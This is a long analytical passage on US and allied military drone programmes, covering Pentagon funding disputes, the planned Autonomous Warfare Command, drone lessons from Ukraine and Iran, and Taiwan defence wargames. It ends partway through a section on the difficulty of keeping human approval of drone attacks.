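Most of this money has not arrived. The $54.6 billion depended on a reconciliation bill, according to Newsinfo's *В США затеяли перестройку военных сил*, a Russian news report. Reconciliation is a budget procedure that would have let Republicans pass the bill without Democratic votes. The administration wanted $350 billion for defence through reconciliation. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that the House voted for a budget plan that allowed only $60 billion, and the Senate had not adopted one.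 In November 2026 Democrats won majorities in both chambers, which they will control from January. By early December, Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* was reporting that Republicans no longer saw a way to pass the bill.

The regular budget contains much less. MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill* reports that in June the House Appropriations Committee approved $1 billion for DAWG and called the administration's reliance on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated". The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill summary, *Defense, 2027*, lists an additional $3 billion for the group. Even combined, the two sums would be less than a tenth of the request.

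The dispute is partly about what kind of spending drones require. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the request a one-time generational investment, according to UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that progress on drones and other priorities needs steady yearly increases, not "one-time infusions of cash alone". The senators have a good argument about drones, because a stockpile bought one year needs money for updates the next.

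The Pentagon is running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December 2026. The law holds spending at the previous year's level and generally forbids new programmes and faster production, so a drone due to enter production this autumn has to wait. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that without the reconciliation money "we just won't be able to buy as much or move as fast". Defense Daily's *Pentagon May Make ‘Tradeoffs’ For Low-Cost Autonomous Tech Without Reconciliation Funds* adds that the department might then favour cheap autonomous weapons over more elaborate ones.

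### Drone Dominance

The largest purchases by number come from Drone Dominance, which Hegseth announced in December 2025. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, reports that the Pentagon plans to spend $1 billion over four phases and buy more than 200,000 one-way attack drones by 2027. That is at most $5,000 per drone. The money comes from a 2025 reconciliation law, so this programme is less exposed to the current budget dispute.

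Each phase begins with a competition called a Gauntlet, in which military operators fly the companies' drones and score them. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reports the results so far. The first Gauntlet, in Georgia in early 2026, led to orders for about 30,000 drones. In the second, in Colorado, operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 types of drone, and the Pentagon now plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners. That would bring orders in the first two phases to about 90,000, and the Pentagon would need at least 110,000 more from the last two.

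These are mostly single drones. Operators flew them in the competitions, and Harper's reported results cover how far the drones went and how each model ranked. One winning company is called Swarm Defense Technologies, but its ranking does not show whether its drones can divide targets among themselves.

Range improved between the two competitions. Only 24% of the drones in the first reached 10 km, while in the second all 11 types that operators tested at long distance reached 15 km. The figures are not quite comparable, because the second counts types rather than individual drones, and a type may reach 15 km on one flight and fail on another. The Pentagon calls the long-distance part of the competition "deep strike", but 15 km is about a ninth of the width of the Taiwan Strait, so these drones too would need a carrier or a launch site on the island.

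### Deliveries to Central Command

The Pentagon has published better figures for the drones it sent to US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. During 2026 the command received more than 1,300 one-way attack drones, over 100 uncrewed surface and underwater vessels, and more than 24,000 systems for stopping enemy drones, at a total cost of $782 million (ExecutiveGov, 2026).

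More than 90% of these items were for defence against drones, so "thousands of unmanned and counter-drone systems" is a misleading measure of the size of the attacking force the United States has built. The attack drones alone would fall short of Replicator's "multiple thousands". ExecutiveGov describes them as weapons for precise, long-distance strikes and doesn't mention coordination between them.

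The deliveries also went to a different region from the one Hicks had in mind. The office responsible says it will extend them to the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Hegseth set up that office in July 2026 to oversee nearly all the Pentagon's drone and counter-drone programmes, including DAWG and the DIU, but the office does not control the largest ones. Newsinfo reports that the Air Force kept control of its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, jet-powered drones meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, and plans to have at least 500 by 2032.

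### Project Agincourt and the Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced that the United States would create an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. A temporary team, Project Agincourt, has a year to prepare it. Owen West leads the team with Max Strasiser. West, a former Marine and Goldman Sachs energy trader, directed the DIU. Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL, developed uncrewed systems for special forces.

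The project takes its name from the battle of 1415 in which a smaller English army with longbows defeated a larger French one. Hegseth compared the longbow to cheap drones that can defeat expensive older weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, points out that France went on to win the war, which makes the comparison a little awkward for a strategy meant to work against an opponent with more factories and people.

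Hegseth justified a new command mainly by the need to adapt quickly. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, quotes him saying that Ukraine's lesson is that a military needs a system built to adapt, not "that one type of drone wins wars". At present an American unit that finds a drone useless against a new jammer has to persuade a separate purchasing office to change it. Project Agincourt is meant to put operators and companies in direct contact and give frontline units more say over spending.

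Combatant commands normally direct forces in operations, while the Army, Navy and other services recruit people and buy equipment. The new command would do some of both. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress* explains that "service-like authorities" would give it control over people, money and purchasing. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service would also set up its own component of the command.

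A memo of 30 November 2026 requires Project Agincourt to discuss the new powers with Congress by the end of December and propose a commander to the president by 7 January 2027, and says the command should begin operating by 1 October. It describes the command's mission as building and sustaining cheap uncrewed forces "while winning the cost exchange".

Congress has not authorised the command. The Senate's draft of the yearly defence policy bill provides for a similar Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, but the bill stalled in July, and both chambers' versions expire on 3 January unless Congress passes a final one. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that support for the command in the final bill is in doubt. The memo's fallback is for the defence secretary to delegate powers he already has. That would probably allow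 a headquarters to start work, though with less control over the services' money than Hegseth wants.

Mark Cancian, a CSIS analyst cited by Newsinfo, doubts that one command can cover every kind of drone. A drone can be a $500 quadcopter or a $150 million reconnaissance aircraft, and the services need them for different jobs. An infantry company that loses ten quadcopters a week and a navy squadron that flies a handful of large aircraft have little in common except that their aircraft are uncrewed. Cancian's objection is weaker for small attack drones, which several services want to buy in large numbers and update often.

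### The software for swarming

Only a small part of what the Pentagon has publicly described is for swarming. The clearest case is Replicator's second group of systems, which Hicks and Sherman say emphasised software for reliable communications, command and control, and cooperation between different kinds of drone in a contested area. Hicks used central funds for this software and told the services to find their own money for any additional drones. This division was sensible because an Army office has good reason to buy an Army drone but much less reason to pay for software that lets the drone work with a Navy boat.

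The work continues in Project Swarm Forge, which belongs to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. *U.S. military debuts new Task Force Easy* (Vincent, 2026) reports that this new unit leads part of the project. Yet its commander, Colonel Michael Penn, said its initial focus was on one-way attack drones that pilots fly by video. The unit is thus improving drones that each need a pilot while also working on software that would let drones cooperate.

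In October 2026, the Pentagon absorbed DAWG into a new task force for autonomous warfare. A large share of DAWG's $54.6 billion could have gone to coordinating software, but the budget total doesn't show how much did.

Numbers of drones and sorties are also poor evidence of swarming. A useful test would send the same drones against the same targets with and without the coordinating software, while jammers interfered and some drones failed. If the software works, the drones should hit more targets with it. The Gauntlet results do not include such a comparison.

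### Casualties, speed and factories

Hicks gave several reasons for Replicator that would apply even if China had a smaller military. One was that drones "put fewer people in the line of fire". This is plainly true of a drone that replaces a crewed aircraft over enemy territory, but less true of one with a range of 15 km, because its pilot, or at least the person who launches it, has to be that close to the target. In Taiwan that would often mean being near a beach under Chinese attack.

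Hicks also argued that the military could build, field and upgrade drones faster than larger weapons. She and Sherman connect this to the armed services' past slowness to change. Robert Gates, defense secretary during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, struggled to persuade Air Force leaders that Predator and Reaper drones should be a lasting part of their force. Later the Navy spent years on a carrier-based drone to watch and strike distant targets, then turned it into a refuelling aircraft. Hicks had seen both episodes and concluded that the services would not change quickly unless senior leaders pushed them.

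Her model was Gates's purchase of thousands of mine-resistant trucks, whose passengers suffered about 75% fewer casualties than those in Humvees. But the trucks were a finished product bought with an almost unlimited wartime budget, while Replicator used newer technology and had to be funded from ordinary budgets.

The third aim was to reform the defence industry. The Chinese company DJI had almost cornered the commercial market for small drones and made many of their parts, so the Pentagon had to avoid relying on a supply chain dominated by its likely opponent. A large, visible order would give American companies a reason to build factories. Hicks and Sherman write that Replicator "was never just about buying drones", and that her adviser first presented the idea as a "Trojan Horse" for wider reform. If one accepts this aim, Replicator's success does not depend only on how many drones arrived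 by August 2025. But the aim also makes failure harder to recognise, since officials can point to a better purchasing process when the drones are late.

### Criticisms and replies

Critics complained about secrecy almost immediately. In October 2023 the chairman of a House Armed Services subcommittee opened a hearing by asking what Replicator was and whether it could work. Bryan Clark, a defence analyst at the Hudson Institute, testified that officials had said little about it except that it would field thousands of systems in two years. Some company executives were blunter, and one reportedly called it "baseless PR spin".

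Hicks and Sherman reply that they kept the details secret because China would try to steal them, but announced the general plan because they wanted China to worry about it. There is some tension between these aims. Secrecy is useful because a Chinese engineer who knows which radio a drone uses can start building a jammer, but drones deter an invasion only if Chinese leaders believe that they exist and work. Beijing noticed Replicator, since Chinese state television covered it within days, but Chinese commentators called the plan "wishful thinking" and "a fantasy". They may have said this as propaganda, but an outside observer can't tell without more information.

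A related objection is that a number of drones is not a plan for using them. Hicks and Sherman answer that Indo-Pacific Command had already asked for such systems and that military commands confirmed the need before Hicks chose anything. This is good evidence that commanders wanted the drones, but it does not show how the drones would get within range of an invasion fleet, who would launch them, or how they would find ships after losing contact with their operators. Plans covering these points may exist in secret, but outsiders could not check them.

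Other critics thought the schedule was too short for the software. *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment* (Klare, 2023) quotes an executive at the drone company Shield AI who said it was "dangerous" to design the software for the Air Force's combat drone before the aircraft existed. He thought a tested combination of the two was "still years away". Hicks answered that Replicator sped up promising work already under way and did not rush unfinished designs into production. That answer is stronger for the drones than for the software in the second group, which had to connect many different systems.

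Mike Gallagher, the Republican congressman who chaired the 2023 hearing, worried that Replicator would take money from long-range anti-ship missiles, which are also meant to sink an invasion fleet. Hicks assured him it would not, and the Pentagon looked for unspent money in less important accounts.

The longest-running criticism is that the Pentagon is slow. Penn, the commander of Task Force Easy, said in October 2026 that "we don't outpace our enemy" in adapting new technology, and the Senate Appropriations Committee complained of a "lagging pace" in buying it. According to the Department of Defense, Hicks had said in 2024 that fielding drones within two years was a great improvement on the old process, which would have taken most of a decade. She and Sherman also blame Congress, which passed the 2024 defence budget six months late and did not pass one for 2025.

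Nine months from a speech to a first delivery is fast for the Pentagon, but in a war the more relevant comparison is with other countries' production. Hicks and Sherman themselves write that Iran, Ukraine and Russia routinely produce tens of thousands of attritable systems a month. If Drone Dominance buys all 200,000 drones over two years, it will average a little over 8,000 a month.

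## What recent wars and Taiwan wargames show

Ukraine is the best test so far of whether cheap drones can make up for a shortage of soldiers. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports the president's claim in July that the country was making 10 million drones a year and aiming for 20 million. At the current rate he claimed, Ukraine would make as many drones in about a week as the Drone Dominance program is due to buy by 2027. His figure is compatible with an estimate by Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, in RBC-Ukraine's *В этом году в Украине произвели 8-9 миллионов FPV-дронов* (2026). Firsov expects Ukraine to make eight to nine million of the small drones that pilots fly by video this year, not counting bombers, fixed-wing drones or interceptors.

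Neither man published a count, but deliveries have clearly risen. By October the defence ministry had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026). (The headline is slightly off, since 3.7 times as many is an increase of 270%.)

### Russian losses and lost ground

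On 27 October the ministry announced that its drones had killed or severely wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers since January. The Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026) reports that drones caused 32,739 of the 46,230 such casualties in September, or about 70%.

Ukrainian units film each hit, and Brave1, a Ukrainian defence innovation body, verifies it. Confirmed hits earn the units points that they can exchange for more drones, so they have good reason to film everything and some reason to exaggerate. ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) reports the same total, but ArmyInform is the Ukrainian military's own outlet.

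NATO's estimate makes the claim look plausible. A senior official quoted in Fakti.bg's *NATO* (2026) said about 450,000 Russians had been killed or wounded between January and 1 December, with roughly 50,000 a month since September. Subtracting November leaves about 400,000 for the first ten months, and 302,000 is about three quarters of that. The comparison is rough because the Ukrainian figure leaves out lighter wounds and NATO may rely partly on Ukrainian reports.

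The Russian advance in Ukraine has almost stopped. Hindustan Times' *Ten Months of War to Gain 46 Square Miles* (2026), a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, cites figures from the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank. Russia gained 1,874 square miles in 2025 and only 46 in the first ten months of 2026, so its average monthly gain fell by about 97%. In September and October it lost more land than it took. Arab News' *Russian gains in Ukraine restricted in November* reports a small recovery that month, to just under 20 square kilometres (eight square miles).

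Near the front, surveillance drones let commanders watch movement on a screen, and an attack drone can chase a single soldier. Firsov says Russian assault groups had 30 to 50 men early in the war and now have two to four. The zone in which drones make movement deadly now reaches 20 km. A Ukrainian military spokesman said in September that Russia had largely stopped using tanks in assaults.

George Barros, an analyst at the Institute for the Study of War, credits longer-range drones for Ukraine's success in 2026. In 2025, Russian trucks could drive to within about 20 miles of the front with little fear of attack. Ukraine's "midrange" drones have since hit those roads, leaving Russian troops at the front short of ammunition and making it hard for Russia to bring up replacements. If Barros is right, the drones' range mattered at least as much as their number.

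The casualty figures also depend on how heavily Russia attacks. *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again* (Rushton, 2026) links the record losses of October and early November to heavier Russian attacks before peace talks. If Russia sends twice as many men forward, drones will hit more of them even if the drones are no better. Territory is therefore a better measure of success than casualties.

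Bad weather also hampers drones. Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026) reports that Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch for drones, claimed to have hit more than 20,000 Russian soldiers in November. But when Russian troops attacked under fog on 13 November, the branch's daily count fell from 688 the day before to 437, according to Vivdych's *Ukraine’s drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit* (2026). One day is weak evidence, but the count fell even though an attack should have given the pilots more targets than usual.

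On balance, drones have done much to offset Russia's larger numbers this year, at least for a defender. Near Dobropillia, where a Ukrainian officer says Russian troops outnumber his side by about six to one, Russia has gained ground only slowly and with huge losses. Russia could still enlarge its army. The NATO official estimated that it had recruited about 415,000 soldiers this year, 35,000 fewer than it had lost, and said it was preparing a mobilisation that could make up the difference. He gave no figure for Ukraine's losses, so the ratio of Russian to Ukrainian losses remains unclear.

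### Jamming and Russia's own drones

The evidence looked worse for drones two years ago. *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, a study from Harvard's Belfer Center from around the end of 2024, found that drones had become less effective in Ukraine since late summer 2024 because both armies had improved at jamming radio links and faking satellite navigation signals. Ukrainian units had gone back to steering some drones by wire.

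The casualties of 2026 suggest that jamming did not stop the drones for long. *Hellscape for Taiwan* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2026) describes another way around jamming besides wires, a cheap device called pixel lock that Ukrainian companies have developed. Once the pilot has marked a target, the drone can finish the attack without a radio link, as in the semi-autonomous attack described earlier. Pixel lock mainly protects the last part of the flight, so a jammer that cuts the link before the pilot has found a target can still make the attack fail.

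Russia has also increased its drone production. Ukrainian intelligence believes Russia planned to make 7.3 million video-piloted drones in 2026, about three million more than the year before. CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024) warned that Ukraine could not match the growth of Russian production. Ukraine now seems to have matched it with European money, though both countries' figures come from Ukrainian sources.

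If the figures are right, Ukraine has at most a small lead in drones, so it can't have stopped a larger army simply by having more of them. A better explanation is that plentiful drones on both sides hurt the attacker, who has to cross open ground while a dug-in defender can stay hidden. For most of 2026, Russia was the one attacking.

Ukraine's counterattack around Lyman, Operation Vivaldi, shows that this advantage can be overcome. Drones first damaged Russian supply lines. When the ground assault began in September, Ukrainian forces hit Russian drone pilots, and armoured vehicles moved forward in a way they had not since early in the war. The Ukrainian commander says his troops had retaken 107 square miles by mid-October. Barros cautions that this was one of Ukraine's best corps and had ample resources. A future attacker could copy the method by targeting the defender's drone pilots first.

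### Few signs of real swarms

Almost all of this evidence concerns large numbers of drones, not drones that coordinate with one another. CNAS found in 2024 that people piloted most drones in Ukraine and coordinated their actions. The Belfer Center found that software helped attack drones navigate, recognise targets and resist jamming, but that they still needed human intervention to operate. In Firsov's account from late 2026, coordination still happens at a command post, where an officer watches the screens.

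Some drones do not fit neatly into these categories, such as those that could prioritise among targets after losing their signal in the June 2025 strike on Russian bombers. Swarming still seems to be mainly in development. In October 2026 The Kyiv Independent listed a British agreement to use Ukrainian battlefield data "to develop AI drone swarms". The war in Ukraine is therefore much better evidence for using large numbers of cheap drones than for using swarms. It also does not show how often unsupervised software would choose the wrong target, since pilots have made most of the choices.

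### The war with Iran

In the 2026 war with Iran, the United States had to defend against cheap drones. WHMI reported that Iranian drone attacks were straining American air defences and that Ukraine was offering low-cost interceptors. If defenders fired two Patriot missiles at each of 300 Shaheds, they would use up the roughly 600 that Lockheed Martin made in 2025. At the prices given earlier, the drones would cost Iran about $10 million and the missiles would cost the United States about $2 billion. Defenders also use guns, jamming and cheaper missiles, so $2 billion is an upper estimate of what such a raid would cost them.

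The United States also sent one-way attack drones to the region, but most of the deliveries to Central Command described earlier were systems for stopping drones, which suggests that American commanders considered defence more urgent. The delivery figures do not cover what the drones hit, so they are not enough to judge whether either side's drones were worth the money. Using up an enemy's interceptors is also a lesser achievement than stopping an attack, which is what drones would have to do for Taiwan.

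### The hellscape concept

In June 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, said he wanted "to turn the Taiwan Strait into an unmanned hellscape" if China invaded. He said drones would make the Chinese force "utterly miserable" and give other American forces time to arrive.

Stacie Pettyjohn and Molly Campbell of CNAS worked out a detailed version in February 2026. They start from the point that an invasion of Taiwan would already be hard. By one estimate, the Chinese navy's landing ships can carry 19,000 troops in one trip, while the Allies landed about 156,000 on the first day in Normandy. China plans to add civilian ships, but its landing ships would still have to cross repeatedly. A ship due to make five crossings would fail to deliver five loads of troops if it sank on the way to the first landing, but only one if it sank on the way to the last.

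Under this plan, Taiwan's small mobile units would hide to survive the opening bombardment, wait for the Chinese fleet, and then attack it in four layers. Taiwan would not try to stop the bombardment, because China has enough missiles to saturate Taiwan's defences.

| Layer | Distance from the beach | Main weapons | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer | 80 to 40 km | Long-range attack drones, decoys, drone boats, underwater drones, cruise missiles | Damage ships and use up their interceptors |
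| Middle | 40 to 5 km | Sea mines, attack drones with a range of 50 to 100 km | Slow the landing craft and break up their schedule |
| Final run | Last 5 km | Small piloted drones, rockets, short-range missiles | Destroy landing craft within sight of the shore |
| Beach | Shoreline | Mines, small drones, anti-tank missiles, armed ground robots | Keep the troops who land from moving inland |

The main obstacle in the outer layer is the Chinese warships' air defence. Pettyjohn and Campbell estimate that a raid of 100 Shahed-type drones and 50 Harpoon cruise missiles would damage about ten ships, while the drones alone would hit only two or three. Working out how much the drones add to the mixed raid would also require an estimate for the 50 missiles alone, since the missiles may cause most of the damage.

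Even so, the drones look cheap. At $35,000 each, 100 of them cost $3.5 million, or between $1.2 million and $1.8 million for each ship hit. A warhead of 50 to 100 kg probably would not sink a warship, but it could wreck the ship's radars and radios. China has more than 140 large surface warships. If every raid did as well as the first, hitting 140 ships would take 14 raids, with 1,400 drones and 700 Harpoons. Taiwan would not need to hit them all, and China would run low on interceptors, but Harpoons are expensive and Taiwan has a limited number.

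The large landing ships would stop in the middle layer and send smaller craft ahead, away from the warships' best defences. Mines would force these craft to travel slowly along predictable routes. Groups of 15 to 20 drones would then attack from several directions, and crews who swerved to avoid them might hit mines. Drones could lay new mines wherever China cleared a path.

Landing craft would cross the last 5 km in waves of about 20, taking roughly ten minutes. Taiwanese soldiers could see them without satellites. Pixel lock would be useful because the landing force might carry jammers. The craft would have to stop on the beach to unload. Pettyjohn and Campbell advise against using artillery there because the shells might clear a way through Taiwan's own minefields.

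This depends on keeping Chinese aircraft from hunting the launch crews. Taiwan would hide its anti-aircraft missiles and fire them in short bursts timed to match its attacks on the Chinese fleet. It would also develop missiles that circle over an area and wait for aircraft, as some Iranian missiles do.

The outer layer does not need a swarm in the strict sense. Picking out the most valuable ships would require long-range communications, which China would jam, so each drone would search on its own and attack any ship it found. This wastes weapons, because two drones may hit the same ship and others may hit the decoys that China is likely to send. The plan makes up for this by using more drones. Commanders would approve a stretch of sea instead of each target, and the software would find the ships.

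The best combat evidence for the plan comes from the Black Sea, where Ukrainian drone boats have sunk large Russian warships. CNAS attributes Ukraine's success there to both drone boats and anti-ship missiles, used in combination. But the Russian ships were not a packed invasion fleet under fighter cover, so the outer layer is still much less tested than the short-range drones of the last two layers.

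### Whose hellscape

Paparo described an American strategy, but Pettyjohn and Campbell think the concept suits Taiwan better. Unless American troops were already on the island, their drones would have to fly much farther than Taiwan's. Drones with that range would cost more, so the United States could buy fewer of them. Taiwan's drones would also still be available if an American president decided not to fight.

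Taiwan is far from having such a force. It can make an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 small drones a year, while the plan calls for tens of thousands of drones of several kinds. The government wants to make 180,000 a year by 2028. Drones built without Chinese parts are expensive, and about NT$900 billion of a proposed NT$1.25 trillion special defence budget would go to American systems. Pettyjohn and Campbell also complain that Taiwan's military sees drones mainly as a way to find targets, and they found no discussion of drone boats or underwater drones.

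Ukraine could build its drone industry during the war and bring in supplies by land. An island under attack probably could not, so Taiwan would have to fight largely with what it had stored. In 2024 CNAS recommended that the United States consider storing short- and medium-range drones on Taiwan in advance, because delivering them once fighting began would be dangerous. It warned that the decision was sensitive because China might react badly.

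The same 2024 report concluded that China was in the best position to use drones in a war over Taiwan, because it already had a large, varied and fairly cheap fleet nearby. This conclusion was based on earlier wars, a database of drone sales and a tabletop exercise. The exercise was a way to generate ideas for using drones, so it is not evidence of who would win. In one of the earlier wars, in Libya in 2019, Chinese-made drones helped one side advance on Tripoli, but the advance failed after Turkey gave the other side drones and air defences.

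### The RAND and Air Force games

Drones do a different job in the wargames that made swarms popular in Washington. TWZ's *Massive Drone Swarm Over Strait Decisive In Taiwan Conflict Wargames* reports a 2022 talk by David Ochmanek, a RAND researcher and former Pentagon official. He said American and allied forces might have only a week to ten days to defeat an invasion of Taiwan, and would have to find hundreds of ships without first controlling the air.

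RAND's simulations put 1,000 drones over Taiwan and the strait, ahead of crewed aircraft. The drones flew nearly as fast as airliners, and each could look like an F-35 fighter to a Chinese radar. Chinese crews would have to either use up expensive missiles on the drones or let them find targets. The drones would combine their views of a ship, identify it and guide a weapon towards it. American fighters could then attack without turning on their radars, which would give away their positions.

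This is a swarm in the full sense, and it depends on communication between the drones. RAND studied eight classes of radio and several kinds of jamming, and concluded that even strong jammers could not break the links at high frequencies if the drones were never more than 10 km apart. This is plausible because a radio signal weakens with the square of distance, so a jammer 100 km away needs roughly 100 times the effective power of a drone 10 km away for its signal to arrive equally strong.

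The advantage shrinks as the enemy shoots drones down. A thousand drones spaced 10 km apart in a square grid would cover 100,000 square kilometres. If only 250 survived and spread out over the same area, they would be 20 km apart and each signal would arrive a quarter as strong. If they stayed closer together, they would leave gaps. Simulation results are a weak guide to how this would go in a real war, against Chinese jammers that nobody outside China has been able to measure.

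The US Air Force gave drones a similar role in a 2020 wargame. Most served as sensors, though some carried weapons for attacking small ships. The American side won, but its losses were so heavy that later reports called the victory "pyrrhic". Lieutenant General Clint Hinote said drones launched from Taiwan could be small and cheap enough to buy in the hundreds. A drone that has to imitate an F-35 at high speed would be hard to build that cheaply.

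Wargame designers also decide in advance what a new weapon can do, so their games can show that a drone swarm would be valuable if it worked, but not that it will work. Ochmanek recalled that the officials who judged one Air Force game were sceptical of "all the magic we were invoking" for the drone network. When one of them asked who would control hundreds of drones, Ochmanek replied that software would, just as it directs thousands of Uber drivers in Manhattan. That is a fair answer about the number of vehicles, but Uber drivers don't face jamming or enemy fire.

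Another problem, which Ochmanek admitted, was that the United States had not solved the threat of missile attacks on the air bases its aircraft would need. A thousand drones that find every Chinese ship are of limited use if the fighters they guide are destroyed on the runway. The hellscape plan avoids this weakness because its drones take off from hidden launchers and do the damage themselves.

### An invasion and a blockade

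Autonomous drones are easiest to justify against an invasion of Taiwan. Hundreds of Chinese ships would be heading for the island's beaches, war would obviously have begun, and jamming would make it hard for people to control each drone. In late 2024 the Belfer Center judged that fully autonomous weapons suited to this task were at least five years away, and that Chinese guns, jammers and microwave weapons would limit simpler ones.

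According to the study, a blockade is China's most likely strategy, and American leaders would probably hold autonomous weapons back during one. China might not call it a blockade. It could announce stricter customs inspections, and its coast guard could board some merchant ships and let others pass. Each side would want the other to give way without a full war, so a president would want to decide personally whether China had crossed a line. A drone set to fire readily could start a war over a customs inspection, but it would accomplish little if set to hold back.

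In theory, the United States could threaten that its drones would automatically attack any Chinese ship entering Taiwanese waters. But China could not check whether the software really had that authority. If Chinese leaders suspected a bluff, they could test it by sending in one coast guard boat, then two. The Belfer Center thinks the Pentagon may instead choose semi-autonomous drones that take orders from people, for example to gather intelligence, escort aircraft or lay advanced mines.

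Wargames support the view that a blockade calls for other equipment. CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) describes 26 games, most with a preset level of violence and five in which the players chose it. Each game ran in weekly turns for up to 20 weeks and tracked which merchant ships got through and how much electricity Taiwan could produce. If nothing got through, Taiwan ran out of coal in week nine and electricity fell to about 20% of normal.

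In one game the United States and Taiwan escorted convoys while China attacked ships offshore. Taiwan's electricity fell to 35% before recovering. The two allies lost more than a hundred merchant ships, and both sides lost hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships. The report's main recommendations concern merchant ships, especially gas carriers, and Taiwan's energy supply. Jennifer Kavanagh, an analyst at the think tank Defense Priorities, said in the discussion that the weapons analysts had urged on Taiwan for an invasion "aren't the capabilities you would need in a blockade".

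Some drones might still help in the more violent blockades, for example by attacking Chinese warships near a convoy. But they can't carry gas, and drones that attack any ship they find would be dangerous to use in waters full of merchant ships. A convincing defence against invasion could also make a blockade more attractive to China. That might be better than an invasion, since CSIS found that a blockade would bring losses and risks for China and would leave both sides chances to back down. But Taiwan could not withstand a blockade alone, which weakens the case for treating drones as a substitute for American help.

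A blockade could also turn into an invasion. Chinese warships enforcing the blockade would already be at sea, so the United States would have less warning of the change. The drones would therefore have to be ready throughout the blockade, even if leaders had ordered their crews not to use them.

### Whether the prospect would deter China

Drones would arguably make war less likely. China's leaders will not invade if they expect their ships to sink, and Taiwan can defend its coast without attacking Chinese cities or leaders. Short-range drones are particularly suitable because a drone with a range of 15 km, launched from a Taiwanese beach, cannot reach the mainland, so China has little reason to mistake it for preparation for an attack. Such drones therefore improve deterrence by denial without making the security dilemma much worse.

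The argument is weaker for longer-range drones. Pettyjohn and Campbell want attack drones with a range of at least 300 km and boats with a range of about 750 km. Their reason is defensive, since these ranges would let launchers all around Taiwan join in and let the weapons approach from unexpected directions. But the same weapons could reach Chinese ports. Ochmanek's drones would also find anti-aircraft missile crews on the mainland so that American forces could kill them. A Taiwanese coastal defence is therefore likely to be more stabilising than an American drone force built to fight from far away.

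Secrecy like that around Replicator is another difficulty, because the drones can deter China only if it believes they exist and would work. Taiwan could show visitors a warehouse of 50,000 drones without giving away their radio frequencies. It would be much harder to prove that the drones could coordinate under jamming without helping Chinese engineers stop them. A large stockpile that China can see is therefore probably a better deterrent than advanced software. Pettyjohn and Campbell suggest that Taiwan publish an unclassified review of its plans, partly to show China that it is ready.

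A drone programme could also tempt China to attack before the drones arrive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese leaders value a successful invasion at +100, a failed one at −100 and the permanent loss of Taiwan at −30. They put the chance of success today at 45%, so the expected value of invading is −10. As long as they can delay the decision without losing anything, they will wait. If they learn that drones will make an invasion hopeless in two years, waiting means losing Taiwan permanently, at −30, and invading now becomes the better choice even though it will probably fail.

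The example assumes that China's leaders would see the loss as permanent and could attack now. They may expect to find an answer to the drones, as armies in Ukraine repeatedly have. China is also still building up its forces, and American officials say Xi Jinping wants them to be able to invade by 2027, so both sides may see a benefit in waiting. Still, the danger of an early attack is a good reason to buy drones quickly and publicise them once they are in place. Taiwan has done nearly the opposite by announcing a production target for 2028, which lets China know about a large force well before it exists.

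Ukraine's drones have held Russia to almost no gains this year, but Russia has kept attacking, and a NATO official thinks it is prepared to take ever greater losses for ever smaller pieces of land. Defeating an attack evidently does not always persuade a leader to give up. A leader who has not yet started a war may be easier to dissuade, since he has less to lose by doing nothing. A failed landing would also be harder to continue than a stalled land war. Russia responded to drones by sending soldiers forward on foot in twos and threes, but China could not get an army across the Taiwan Strait that way.

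None of the games measured what Chinese leaders believe. At the CSIS event, Admiral Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, said that strategists often credit their own policies when no attack happens, without researching why none did. He added that countries tend to choose deterrents that would work on themselves. Americans playing China in a wargame might call off the invasion after losing 50 ships, but Xi might accept the same losses if he thought that giving up meant losing Taiwan for good.

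## Why human approval of each attack is hard to keep

The hellscape plan already omits human approval of each target in its outer layer, because China would probably jam the long-range links that approval needs. Three other pressures push the weaker side to let software decide: a shortage of operators, the speed of some engagements, and the fear that the opponent has already done so.

### Jammed links

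For a human to approve an attack, the drone has to send a picture that the operator can judge, and the operator has to send back a yes or a no. Either transmission can fail, the picture because it contains far more data than the answer, and the answer because the drone's receiver is close to the enemy's jammers.

Suppose 500 drones attack a fleet and jamming cuts 400 of them off from their operators. If a human must approve each attack, only the remaining 100 can attack. The jammers have stopped as many drones as 400 interceptors that never miss, and they can do so again an hour later. For this reason, the Belfer Center expects better defences against drones to make the need for fully autonomous weapons more urgent.

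The problem is smaller near the beach, where drones can trail a fibre-optic cable or use pixel lock for the last part of the flight. It is worst 40 to 80 km out, where an operator may have no picture of the target.

### How many operators 500 drones need

Suppose the links work and each of the 500 drones needs one human decision within ten minutes. If a decision takes 20 seconds, one person can make 30 in that time, so the force needs 17 people.

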